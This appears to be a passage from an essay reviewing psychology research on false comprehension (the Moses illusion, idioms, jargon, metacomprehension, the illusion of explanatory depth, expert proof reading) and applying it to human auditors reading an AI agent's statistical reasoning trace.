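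According to psychologists' theory of "good enough" processing, readers often build a rough meaning that suits the task at hand and don't check its details. Blott and colleagues give the example "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib." Grammatically, this means that Anna dressed herself while the baby played. But many readers finish the sentence believing that Anna dressed the baby, because they formed that idea early and it seemed plausible.

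Readers sometimes overlook a wrong word even though they know the right one, an error psychologists call the Moses illusion. Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most answered "two", although in the Bible Noah built the ark. The researchers had warned participants that some questions might be impossible to answer. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that these participants still gave the tempting answer to 52.3% of such questions, despite having the relevant knowledge. The error rate fell to 26.5% when Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements to mark true or false.

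The original experiment used only four misleading questions. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested 914 people in four experiments, each with 20 misleading and 20 normal questions. Participants could mark any question as unanswerable, but they still fell for between 39% and 53% of the misleading ones, depending on the experiment. In one experiment, the researchers checked afterwards whether participants knew the right names, for example by asking who had really taken the animals onto the ark. Even when participants knew the right name, the error rate was 52%.

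Paying people to be accurate made little difference. In two of the experiments, some participants gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. They fell for 7.8 of the 20 misleading questions on average, compared with 8.9 for those without the incentive. They didn't give more correct answers overall, but chose "don't know" more often. The money seems to have made them more cautious without making them better at spotting the wrong name. Instructions to be accurate may help more. In an experiment by van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans, listed in Büttner's *Moses and the Ark* (2002), people missed 33% of the wrong words when the instructions gave equal weight to speed and accuracy, and 18% when they stressed accuracy.

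Speckmann and Unkelbach think partial matching best explains their results. On this account, readers compare only part of a sentence with what they remember and accept it if enough of it matches. Animals, pairs and an ark all belong to the story of Noah, and Moses is another biblical leader, so readers accept the question even though it names Moses instead of Noah.

In experiments by Barton and Sanford (1993), the surrounding story affected whether people noticed an error in a question. They asked people where the survivors of an accident should be buried. When the accident was a plane crash, between 26% and 46% noticed that survivors would still be alive, depending on the wording. When it was a bicycle crash, between 73% and 93% did. People probably expect deaths in a plane crash, so talk of burial sounds right and they pay less attention to the word "survivors". An auditor reading about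 a clinical trial may similarly expect a new reminder to have had a large effect, and so pay less attention to the word that seems to report one.

The structure of the sentence also affects what readers check. Brédart and Modolo (1988) found that people missed 9% of wrong names when the sentence emphasised the name, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and 34% when it emphasised another word. A short sentence like "The effect is significant" directs attention to the ambiguous word, but readers can notice that they have misread it only if they also know its technical sense.

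### Why related senses are harder to tell apart

Readers are more likely to miss a wrong name when it resembles the right one. In a Dutch experiment by van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990), listed by Büttner, people accepted 29% of statements with a closely related name and 16% of those with a less closely related one. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Noah with Nixon on the ark, almost everyone noticed the error.

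Linguists distinguish homonyms, whose meanings have separate origins, from polysemous words, whose meanings share an origin. González-Fernández and Webb give "bat" as an example of a homonym, since the animal and the piece of sports equipment are unrelated. "Chair" is polysemous, because the person who runs a meeting is named after the seat. A reader who chooses the wrong meaning of "bat" usually ends up with an absurd sentence, which exposes the mistake.

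Most of the troublesome technical terms in statistics have an everyday meaning related to the technical one. Both senses of "biased" involve leaning in one direction, so either can fit the same sentence. An unfair method and one that is off target on average could both produce misleading figures for a clinic, so an auditor who assumes "biased" means unfair could read several more paragraphs without meeting a contradiction.

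This argument extends results about names to word senses, and González-Fernández and Webb's review of earlier research complicates it. Native speakers often learn a new meaning more easily when it is related to one they know. But Klein and Murphy (2001) found that meeting a word in one sense tended to slow people down when they then met it in a related one. Most of this research measured how well people learn meanings or how quickly they recognise them, not whether they notice that they have the wrong one. A core meaning shared with the everyday sense could help people remember the technical sense of "biased" once they have learned it, while making other readers less likely to suspect that it exists.

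### Familiar words in whole passages

The experiments on the crowded ball and on Moses used single sentences, which give readers few chances to discover a mistake. *Effect of Frequency and Idiomaticity on Second Language Reading Comprehension* (Martinez and Murphy, 2011) is closer to an auditor's situation, though its participants were reading a foreign language. It used two sets of four short texts, written with the same common English words. In the first set the words mostly had their usual meanings, while in the second many formed idioms. For example, "large" and "and" could appear separately in the first set and as part of "by and large" in the second.

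They gave both sets to 101 Brazilian adults who were learning English, and varied which set came first. Without being told to look for idioms, participants marked seven statements about each text as true or false, then estimated how much of the text they had understood, from 5% to 100%.

| | Texts with few idioms | Texts with many idioms |
|---|---|---|
| Statements marked correctly | 86% | 53% |
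| Participants' own estimate of their comprehension | 87% | 60% |
| Average time for the set | 10.9 minutes | 14.7 minutes |

All but two of the participants did worse on the idiomatic texts. Many of them evidently noticed the difficulty, since their estimates of their own comprehension fell by 27 percentage points and they took longer. But their actual comprehension fell further, by 33 points. The average estimate was about one point too high on the texts with few idioms, which could be chance, and almost eight points too high on the idiomatic texts, which is very unlikely to be chance. Seventy of the 101 participants overestimated their comprehension of the idiomatic texts, by 17 points on average.

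The real overestimate may be larger than eight points, because guessing alone would get about half of the true-or-false statements right. If participants understood a share *k* of what the test asked about and guessed the rest, they would score *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. A score of 86% would then correspond to 72% understood, and a score of 53% to only 5%. The average estimate would be 15 points too high for the first set and 55 for the second. These figures overstate the gap, because participants rated their understanding of the whole text while many of the statements tested the idioms, so someone could follow most of a text and still get those statements wrong.

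Some participants weren't guessing. One man claimed to have understood 100% of a text that used the expressions "it's about time" and "a little over the hill", but his answers suggest that he thought the writer had a problem with time and lived on a hill. Across the four idiomatic texts, he got 9 of 28 statements right and estimated his comprehension at 94% on average. This is a clear case of false comprehension, although Martinez and Murphy didn't ask participants to explain their reasoning, so nobody knows how many others read the idioms the same way.

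Martinez and Murphy connect their results with the work of Batia Laufer, a specialist in vocabulary learning. In 1989 she used the term "deceptively transparent" for words that learners wrongly think they know. Some learners broke "infallible" into parts and decided it meant "cannot fall", and others took "nevertheless" to mean "always more". Laufer pointed out that readers try to work out a word's meaning only if they realise they don't know it.

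In an experiment by Bishop (2004), which Martinez and Murphy describe, readers looked up unknown single words significantly more often than equally unknown multiword expressions with the same meanings. Participants in earlier idiom studies guessed meanings more successfully than the Brazilian learners did, perhaps because they knew that the researchers were testing them on idioms.

Judging a text's difficulty by how common its words are can hide this problem. Martinez and Murphy analysed a paragraph from *The Economist* in which 64 of the 67 words counted, or 96%, were among the 2,000 most common word families in English. By that measure, a learner who knew those words should have had little trouble. But 23 of them belonged to seven expressions such as "a host of" and "pull out all the stops". Without those, the learner could be expected to understand only 61% of the words. A legibility score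 for reasoning traces would have the same weakness if it relied on word frequency.

Eight native speakers also took the test and got almost every statement right in both sets, so the idioms caused trouble only for people who hadn't learned them. An auditor without statistical training may be in a similar position with "significant" and "biased". The comparison has limits. Martinez and Murphy think their texts contained more idioms than ordinary writing does, which may have put readers on their guard. A single technical term in a long trace would give an auditor less warning. But an auditor who is fluent in English has more attention to spare for the content than a learner does.

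### How unfamiliar jargon affects readers

Unfamiliar terms slow readers down and make them feel that they understand less. In *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, Shulman and colleagues (2020) tested this with 650 adults. Participants read one paragraph each on self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue, according to Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics*. About half read versions full of jargon such as "remote ergonomic console", while the others read plain phrases such as "separate control panel". Jargon made the paragraphs harder to process, even when the researchers provided definitions. It also made readers feel less a part of the scientific community, which lowered their interest and their sense of having understood.

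Difficulty can make readers more careful. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, printed the question about Moses in either an easy or a difficult font. Fewer people gave the wrong answer with the difficult font. But fewer also gave the right answer to a normal question, so the difficult font seems to have made them distrust whatever answer came to mind first.

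Unfamiliar jargon doesn't always make readers cautious. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants, in which jargon could make an explanation more satisfying even though people found it harder to understand. Readers assumed that the terms filled gaps in an otherwise incomplete explanation. An auditor might therefore know that "heteroscedastic" is unclear to them and still accept the step, trusting that the agent has a good reason for it.

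Plain wording doesn't necessarily cause overconfidence. Some earlier research suggested that texts without jargon make readers too sure of their own judgement and less inclined to consult an expert. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* describes a survey of 1,192 people that did not reproduce these effects. However, the plain texts in such studies are meant to be taken at face value, whereas "biased" in "The estimator is biased" is a technical term.

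## How readers judge their own understanding

An auditor reading a trace decides after each passage whether to carry on, reread it or ask somebody. That decision depends on metacomprehension, a reader's judgement of how well they have understood a text. Decades of research suggest that people are only a little better than chance at picking out the texts they have understood best. False comprehension may therefore persist because readers don't notice which passages they have misunderstood.

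### Overconfidence and relative accuracy

In a typical experiment, participants read several texts, predict their score on a test of each one, and then take the tests. Researchers compare the predictions with the scores in two ways. Overconfidence is a reader's average prediction minus their average score. Relative accuracy is the correlation between a reader's predictions and scores across the texts, so it is high when readers predict their highest scores for the texts they understood best.

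A reader can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In this invented example, two auditors read the same four passages and get the same test scores.

| Passage | Both auditors' test score | Auditor A's confidence | Auditor B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| 3 | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| 4 | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| Average | 45% | 75% | 45% |

Auditor A is overconfident by 30 percentage points, while B's overconfidence is zero. Researchers often measure relative accuracy with Goodman and Kruskal's gamma. They take every pair of passages and check whether the one with the higher rating also has the higher score. If *C* pairs agree and *D* disagree, leaving out ties, gamma is (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D*), which runs from −1 to 1. Four passages make six pairs. All six agree for A, so A's gamma is 1. For B, two agree and four disagree, so B's gamma is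 −0.33.

If each auditor rechecked the two passages they felt least sure of, A would return to passages 3 and 4, which both auditors understood worst, while B would return to passages 1 and 2, which B understood best. An audit team that looked only at average confidence would still prefer B. Papers from the 1980s confusingly call relative accuracy "calibration", a word that more often means the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

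Relative accuracy is low in most studies. In a meta-analysis, Prinz and colleagues (2020) found an average correlation of 0.24 when readers had no special help, and reviews of research on adult readers give an average of about 0.27. If 0.24 is a gamma, a reader who had to say which of two texts they understood better would be right 62% of the time ((1 + 0.24)/2), compared with 50% by guessing.

Some studies have found correlations close to zero, possibly because their texts covered overlapping topics, which could make it harder for readers to distinguish their understanding of one text from that of another. An auditor may have the same difficulty, because the passages of a trace usually concern a single task. The language learners in Martinez and Murphy's study of idioms noticed which set of texts was harder, but the two sets differed far more than neighbouring passages in a trace normally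 would.

People are much better at judging their memory for simpler material. In some conditions, they predict almost perfectly whether they will remember things like the definitions of key terms. An auditor might therefore judge correctly that they can recite the definition of "bias" but be wrong about whether they have understood a paragraph that uses it.

Guessing may make some readers look worse at judging themselves than they are, a concern that Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021) investigated. Someone who guesses on a question with four options, and reports low confidence, will still be right a quarter of the time. Each lucky guess pairs low confidence with a correct answer, which lowers gamma. People who know little guess more often, so the problem affects them most.

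People who learn more easily do not seem to be better judges of what they have learned. *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors* reports a meta-analysis covering 2,406 people, in which the better learners were slightly worse at telling which items they would remember. That research concerned memory, so the result may not hold for understanding a text.

### Contradictions that readers missed

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, used contradictions to measure how often readers feel sure of a particular passage they have failed to understand, which a correlation across texts doesn't show. They showed 94 students the contradictions in a practice text, then asked them to read three short texts each and look for contradictions. Two of the three texts ended with adjacent sentences that contradicted each other. In one about politics, one sentence described frequent swings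 in public opinion, and the next explained why public opinion is stable.

After each text, students rated their understanding from 1 ("very little understood") to 4 ("understood very well"). The researchers recorded an "illusion of knowing" when a student missed the contradiction but gave a rating of 3 or 4. Half the students read single paragraphs, while the others read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones.

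The researchers also varied the grammar of the final sentence. In one version, the contradictory words referred back to something the reader was supposed to know already, as in "this stability". In the other, they came as new information at the end of the sentence, as in "thus stabilizing political opinions".

| Text | Contradictory words | Missed the contradiction | Missed it and rated understanding 3 or 4 |
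|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Referred back | 5 of 47 | 3 of 47 (6%) |
| One paragraph | New information | 15 of 47 | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| Three paragraphs | Referred back | 17 of 47 | 11 of 47 (23%) |
| Three paragraphs | New information | 29 of 47 | 24 of 47 (51%) |

The ratings only weakly predicted these misses. Across all four conditions, students gave a rating of 3 or 4 in 142 cases and had missed the contradiction in 45 of them (32%). They gave a lower rating in 46 cases and had missed it in 21 of them (46%). A supervisor who rechecked only the texts with low ratings would have found fewer than a third of the 66 misses. The comparison is rough, since a student who found the contradiction might have given a low rating because the text made no sense.

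Glenberg and colleagues attribute the effect of grammar to how readers connect sentences. When readers see a phrase like "this stability", they look back for what it refers to and find the contradiction. When the same idea is presented as new information, they add it to what they have read without looking for a match. The clinic trace presents "The effect is significant" as new information, so the auditor may not compare it with the 11.6% and 11.9% in the sentence before.

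Students who read three paragraphs may have missed more contradictions because the last sentence had more earlier ideas to connect with, only some of which would expose the contradiction. They don't seem to have been stricter about what counted as a contradiction, since in texts without any, 19% of them reported one in the last two sentences, compared with 15% of those who read single paragraphs. Asking readers to search for faults also leads them to report faults that aren't there.

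In two earlier, unpublished experiments, the contradiction was harder to find. Students read a 1,600-word text on visual perception whose last key passage contradicted something they could infer from the earlier text. In the first experiment, 92% of 24 students said they were fairly or very certain that they understood the passage. In the second, 95% were confident, and none said in an interview afterwards that they had noticed the contradiction. But only about half to two-thirds of the students in the second experiment felt confident about the earlier key passages, so many may have lacked the knowledge to find it.

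Readers have a better chance of noticing a contradiction than of noticing most misread words. The students had both halves of the contradiction next to each other on the page, and they knew there might be something to find. An auditor who misreads "biased" may have neither advantage.

### Why a misreading can feel like understanding

Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume they understand a text until something signals an error, such as an unfamiliar technical term. This would explain why someone feels sure of having understood, which missing a contradiction alone does not. Relying on such signals takes little effort, and the assumption is often reasonable. On this account, an auditor who reads the familiar word "significant" gets no signal and continues to assume they've understood it.

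The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) reports growing evidence that feelings of comprehension are often inferences, although people may think such feelings directly reflect how much they know. Readers seem to infer their understanding partly from how easily they read a text and how familiar its subject is.

How easy a sentence is to read is a poor guide to whether a reader has understood a familiar word in the right sense. In the eye-tracking research described in the previous section, readers spent no longer on an ambiguous noun than on an unambiguous one when nothing before it suggested the rarer meaning. Conversely, jargon is hard to process even when it is defined, so a reader who has just read a term's definition may still feel unsure of a sentence they have understood correctly.

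Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues (1987), in *Enhancing Calibration of Comprehension*, concluded from three experiments that readers probably judge their understanding of a text by their familiarity with its general subject rather than by how much they have learned from it. Readers' judgements improved when they first took a practice test that showed them how they were doing.

Familiarity helps people judge which subjects they understand better. In *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, Glenberg and Epstein gave 16 texts on physics and music theory to students who had taken varying amounts of coursework in each. Students tended to be more confident in the subject where they performed better, but those with more expertise in a subject were worse at judging their understanding of texts within it.

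A hospital manager auditing the clinic trace might feel sure of the passage because they know a lot about missed appointments. But its meaning depends on the statistical terms "significant" and "biased". A statistician who had never worked in a clinic might feel less familiar with the subject and still read those words correctly.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can also overestimate their understanding when they interpret every word correctly. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of a person who thinks they know how a toilet works but may be surprised at how hard it is to explain. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). People believe they can explain how something works, but become less confident when they try.

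*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes an experiment in which participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a can opener and a zip. For four of the items, they then wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step caused the next. They answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again on the same scale. In several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before.

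The drop in people's ratings was largest for knowledge of how things work. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) note in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* that it was much smaller for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for narratives, such as the plots of films. Ratings did not drop for procedures, such as cooking pasta. If the task had just made people tired or modest, those ratings should have fallen too.

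Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, summarise four explanations for the difference:

- **Memory of what one has seen.** Someone who has used a zip for years may expect to remember how its parts fit together, then find that their mental image of it lacks the detail.
- **Names mistaken for mechanisms.** A person who can name and describe the main parts of a device often assumes that they understand how the whole thing works.
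- **No clear finishing point.** People know at once whether they can name a capital city, but it is harder to tell what a complete explanation of a lock would include.
- **Little practice.** Most people recall facts and carry out procedures every day, but they seldom explain a complex mechanism from beginning to end.

The greatest risk for an auditor is probably to mistake knowing a method's name for knowing how it works, since a trace often names its methods without describing them. An auditor who reads that the agent used a shrinkage estimator and left out the baseline rates can repeat both facts to a colleague, and this may feel like understanding the analysis.

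### Knowing a word, its sense and its mechanism

An auditor can recognise the word "shrinkage", perhaps from a clothing label, without knowing what it means in the clinic trace. They can also know that it means the estimator pulls each clinic's figure towards the overall average, without knowing how far it pulls each figure or why. An auditor who knows this mechanism could predict, for example, that the estimator will pull the figure for a clinic with 40 bookings further than the figure for one with 40,000, because chance affects the smaller clinic's figure more.

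A reader falsely comprehends a familiar term when they know the word but take it in the wrong sense. A reader who has the right sense can still be subject to the illusion of explanatory depth, believing they understand the mechanism better than they do. That reader can correctly report what the agent did, but can't tell whether it was sensible or done properly. Asking readers to define the term only checks whether they have the right sense. To check whether they understand the mechanism, the audit team would have to ask them what would happen in a different case.

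People also confuse knowing how a device works with knowing how to use it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. They want to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. Similarly, an auditor who knows that a shrinkage estimator is used to handle noisy clinic figures may think they understand how it handles them.

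### Replications and criticisms

Other researchers have found the illusion in children, in experts, and in people's understanding of bicycles, voting and mental disorders. Johnson and colleagues (2016) found that reflecting deeply on an explanation also lowered people's ratings of their knowledge, but by less than writing it out.

Participants who don't expect a test may at first rate their understanding too highly. Rozenblit and Keil, quoted in the Skeptophilia blog post *The illusion of understanding*, found that ratings still dropped when they warned people about the test, but by less.

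A more serious criticism is that "How does this work?" is ambiguous. Participants who first rate how well they can use a can opener and later rate how well they understand its mechanism will give a lower rating the second time, even if both ratings are accurate. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* supports this criticism, because people rated their understanding lower when the wording made clear that the question was about a mechanism. Rozenblit and Keil had tried to prevent the problem by teaching participants what each level of the scale meant, but some may still have misread the familiar phrase in its easier sense, which could explain part of the drop.

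Silk-Eglit and Kurtz question Rozenblit and Keil's claim that people overestimate their explanatory knowledge more than other kinds. They consider the role of relational processing, or thinking about how things relate to one another. Understanding a mechanism involves many relations between its parts, while knowing a country's capital involves only one. If relations are the cause, people could also overestimate their understanding of other material that depends on them, such as an argument in which each step relies on several earlier ones. Many reasoning traces contain such arguments.

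### How jargon makes a weak explanation satisfying

An explanation can also satisfy readers who know that they don't fully understand it. In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments on scientific jargon, some participants read a circular explanation of why certain sweets give off light when crushed, which said little more than that crushing them can produce light. Others read a version that added colliding "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves". The added terms raised satisfaction by about 0.7 points on the rating scale. When the terms replaced plain words instead, satisfaction rose by 0.4 points.

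The benefit of jargon disappeared when the explanation was complete, covering each step from the static electricity that crushing produces to the visible light. Adding jargon to this explanation did not make participants more satisfied, and replacing its plain words with jargon made them less satisfied. People could tell that the circular explanation had gaps when it contained no jargon, but technical terms seemed to fill those gaps.

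This happened even when readers knew nothing about the terms. Cruz and Lombrozo replaced some of the terms with invented words, such as "dryholysis" for "hydrolysis", and people still found the circular explanations more satisfying than those without jargon. The effect also appeared when the explanations were written as social media posts. These readers had accepted that a word they didn't know explained something, which is a different error from mistaking an everyday sense for a technical one.

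Suppose an agent writes, "I removed three clinics because of heteroscedasticity." The term means that the amount of random variation differs between clinics, which alone is no reason to remove any. If the agent had written, "I removed three clinics because they vary," even an auditor without statistical training could have seen that a reason was missing.

Jargon also affected how well people thought they could explain a phenomenon themselves. In one experiment, 512 people read two circular explanations with jargon and two without, and then wrote their own.

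Before writing their own explanations, readers expected them to be rated about half a point higher if they had read jargon. After writing, they lowered that expectation for the phenomena with jargon and raised it slightly for the others. In a subsample of 374 people, only 22% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any.

Cruz and Lombrozo then asked other people to rate these explanations. On average, the writers underestimated the quality of their work, although Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that reading jargon would make them overestimate it. Among writers who had read jargon but left it out, expectations didn't reliably predict other people's ratings until after they had written their explanations. As with auditor B, average confidence alone wouldn't have revealed this problem.

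### Explanations of AI predictions

Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of an AI system's outputs also produce an illusion of explanatory depth. Their participants acted as private lenders and saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a predicted risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The predictions came from a random forest, a model that combined the votes of 100 decision trees.

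The explanations came from SHAP, a widely used method that divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the facts the model used. The average risk here was 32%. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by seven percentage points. Participants saw such effects as red or blue shading in a table, and could also change a borrower's details to see how the prediction changed.

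Forty people, recruited through a university mailing list, took part supervised by a moderator, and 107 took part online without one. Most said they had no practical knowledge of AI. Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages.

| When participants rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
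| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing in writing how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After trying to predict its outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how well they had done | 3.73 | 3.64 |

After seeing their test results, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. Both groups had done poorly on the eight-question test. The moderated participants got 2.85 questions right on average and the online participants 2.66, while guessing would have produced 1.86.

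Describing the model in writing significantly lowered participants' ratings of their own understanding only in the moderated group. The online participants spent less time writing than the moderated group (6.7 minutes compared with 10.9) and less than half as long exploring the explanations. They were also more confident in their predictions but made larger errors. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining something to oneself corrects overconfidence only when people are willing to make the effort. That is plausible, but the researchers also recruited the two groups differently, so effort may not be the whole reason.

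The last drop in ratings is weaker evidence for an illusion of explanatory depth than the drop after writing. Anyone who learns that they got fewer than three of eight questions right has good reason to lower their rating, whatever kind of knowledge the questions tested. The explanations also can't have caused all of the overestimate, because the online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 before they had seen any explanations and ended below that.

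Comments from six participants who thought aloud show how a correct explanation of one case can lead to a wrong idea of the whole model. All six realised that the borrower's details interacted, but they often misjudged how much this mattered. Some remembered simple rules based on a few details and missed that another detail, such as gender, also affected the prediction. An auditor could make the same mistake with a trace by correctly reading why an agent chose a method for one clinic and then assuming it would choose the same method for the others.

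Warren and colleagues (2023) found a similar illusion among users of an AI system that predicted whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. In both studies, the predictions came with structured data about a person. Explanations in fluent prose, like those in a reasoning trace, might produce a stronger or weaker illusion.

Easy access to AI may worsen false comprehension. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one. An auditor who can ask a model to explain any step of a trace might feel they understand a step before asking about it.

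## What expertise changes

A statistician would probably read "significant" and "biased" correctly in the clinic trace. Specialists know more of the technical senses of familiar words, and they seem to check arguments more thoroughly. But hiring them may not be enough for an audit team to avoid false comprehension, because specialists are not clearly better at noticing which passages they have misunderstood, and a specialist from the wrong field may apply the wrong technical sense.

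### Knowing a term and what goes with it

Experts know what a term means and how it connects with other ideas. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates to sort 24 mechanics problems into groups with similar solutions. The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as springs or inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped them by the principle needed to solve them, so they could put a spring problem with an inclined plane problem if both required conservation of energy.

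The study tested how people sort problems, not how they read ambiguous words, but the same kind of knowledge should help an auditor catch a misreading. A statistician would associate "shrinkage estimator" with the technical sense of "biased" and a trade-off between bias and variance, so they would expect the agent to have compared the two. If the agent's code didn't include that comparison, the statistician would have a reason to look again, while a layperson wouldn't know that anything was missing.

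Learning the technical sense of a word may not remove the everyday one. In *Semantic contamination and mathematical proof*, Mejía-Ramos and Inglis argue that the ordinary use of words like "proof" affects how students understand them in mathematics. Students' judgements of arguments suggested that they may hold two contradictory ideas of proof, one about whether an argument convinces them and the other about whether it is valid. An auditor who took one statistics course years ago could know the definition of "significant" and still take it to mean a large effect when reading quickly.

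### How mathematicians and students read proofs

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics undergraduates at Loughborough University as they read six short arguments and judged whether each was a valid proof. Three of the arguments contained clear mistakes, and the validity of the other three was debatable.

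| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Undergraduates who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (clear mistake) | 0 | 9 |
| 4 (clear mistake) | 0 | 11 |
| 6 (clear mistake) | 0 | 8 |
| 2 (debatable) | 7 | 11 |
| 3 (debatable) | 5 | 4 |
| 5 (debatable) | 6 | 11 |

The mathematicians rejected the flawed arguments every time. The undergraduates accepted them in 28 of 54 cases, about as often as if they had guessed. The mistake in argument 6 was the plausible but false claim that every number leaving a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves a remainder of 1. The number 9 leaves a remainder of 1, but its only prime factor, 3, leaves a remainder of 3.

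The mathematicians did not take significantly longer overall than the undergraduates, but they spent a smaller share of their reading time on formulae (45%, compared with 55%). Both groups spent about the same number of seconds on the formulae, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words between them, which contain most of the logic.

Mathematicians also looked from line to line more often than undergraduates did, about 79 times per argument compared with 53. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock suggest that the mathematicians were looking for warrants, the often unstated reasons why one line follows from another.

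They tested this idea on argument 6 by counting how often a reader looked from a line to the one before and back again. Mathematicians did so 14.9 more times at steps that needed a warrant than at steps that did not, while the difference for undergraduates was 5.0. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because six steps needed a warrant and only two did not, so someone who looked back more often at every step would also show a bigger difference.

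Argument 5, a debatable one about logarithms, comes closest to the problem of words with several senses. One mathematician pointed out that textbooks usually define the logarithm first and then use it to define the exponential function. The argument seemed to do the reverse, and she objected that "it's not clear what they're taking as the definitions". Because she knew that the terms could be defined in more than one way, she asked which definition the writer had used.

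### Disputes about the proof study

The mathematicians' disagreement over the debatable arguments challenged a common belief that experts agree on what counts as a proof. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013), a follow-up with 109 mathematicians, again found substantial disagreement about an argument in undergraduate calculus. The researchers concluded that mathematicians have no single standard of validity. The philosopher Giaquinto (2016) disputes that the data support such a striking conclusion.

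Experts may disagree mostly about unusual cases. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) describe a study by Weber and Czocher in which nearly 100 mathematicians judged five arguments. More than 98% agreed on three of them, accepting two textbook proofs and rejecting an argument based only on examples. They were divided over a computer-assisted proof, which 62% accepted, and a purely visual one, which 39% accepted. An audit team can probably rely on one specialist for a routine step, but a second specialist might reach a different verdict on an unusual one.

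Another dispute concerns whether mathematicians skim a proof before reading it closely. Several told Keith Weber in interviews that they do. Inglis and Alcock found no sign of skimming, since mathematicians on average first looked at the last line about halfway through their reading time. Weber and Mejía-Ramos replied that the averages hid some readers who had skimmed. By their count, half of the mathematicians read to the end of argument 5 within the first 30% of their time.

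In *Skimming* (2013), Inglis and Alcock replied that a single early glance at the last line may be noise. One mathematician looked at it after 0.6% of the reading time, then read through the argument roughly in order and did not look at it again until 51%. The critics had also objected that the arguments were too short to show how mathematicians read research. So for *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (2018), Inglis and Alcock recorded ten mathematicians reading papers of 4 to 53 pages, which the mathematicians had chosen from their own fields. None reached the last third of a paper in the first third of their reading time, although 92% of mathematicians in a survey had said that they often skim proofs first.

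Inglis and Alcock acknowledge that mathematicians may use "skim" for a much slower kind of reading than the researchers assumed. If so, the dispute arises partly because the two groups use a familiar word in different senses. Otherwise, experts are wrong about how they read, and an audit team that asks good auditors to describe their method may likewise write a guide to a method that none of them uses.

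The 2012 study is also limited because all the participants came from one university and their task was to find mistakes rather than to understand. The choice of task may not matter much, because Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences in eye movements between the two tasks. But eye movements can't show what meaning a reader gave to a word. The research therefore supports the idea that experts check arguments better, but it doesn't show how often they misread terms.

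### How well experts judge their own understanding

An expert who misreads fewer passages may still be unable to tell which ones. Glenberg and Epstein expected students of physics and music to judge their understanding well in their own subject, partly because the researchers felt that they could do so in theirs. Their participants had taken up to 11 university courses in physics and up to 15 in music. In each of two sessions, participants read 16 one-paragraph texts, rated their confidence that they could correctly judge a conclusion drawn from each text's main principle, and then marked such a conclusion true or false.

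Students with more physics courses answered more questions correctly. But the average gamma, the measure of relative accuracy introduced earlier, was only 0.06 for the music texts and 0.02 for the physics texts, neither distinguishable from zero. For the physics texts, the researchers' model predicted a gamma of 0.32 for a student with no physics courses and an average number of music courses, and 0.02 for a student with an average number of both. Given two physics texts, one understood and one not, the first student would correctly pick the understood text about 66% of the time and the second about 51%. The number of music courses had no such clear effect on gamma for the music texts.

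Glenberg and Epstein suggest that students with some expertise judged their own expertise instead of the text. A physics student would give the physics texts high ratings because he thought he was good at physics. This worked for comparing physics with music, but not for distinguishing one physics text from another. To test the idea, they replaced each student's ratings with ones calculated only from the number of courses taken. Across all 32 texts, the calculated ratings predicted the results as well as the real ones did, with gammas of 0.22 and 0.20.

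The setting probably encouraged this. The students knew the researchers had recruited them because of their coursework, and the texts alternated between the two subjects. A statistician hired by an audit team to check the statistics is in a similar position, and may feel sure they understand a passage because it is about statistics.

Students' confidence ratings were much more accurate when they rated an answer they had just given, with gamma rising to 0.42 for music and 0.36 for physics. Their ratings for a second question about the same text were no more accurate than at the start. Answering a question therefore helped students judge that answer, but not their understanding of the text in general.

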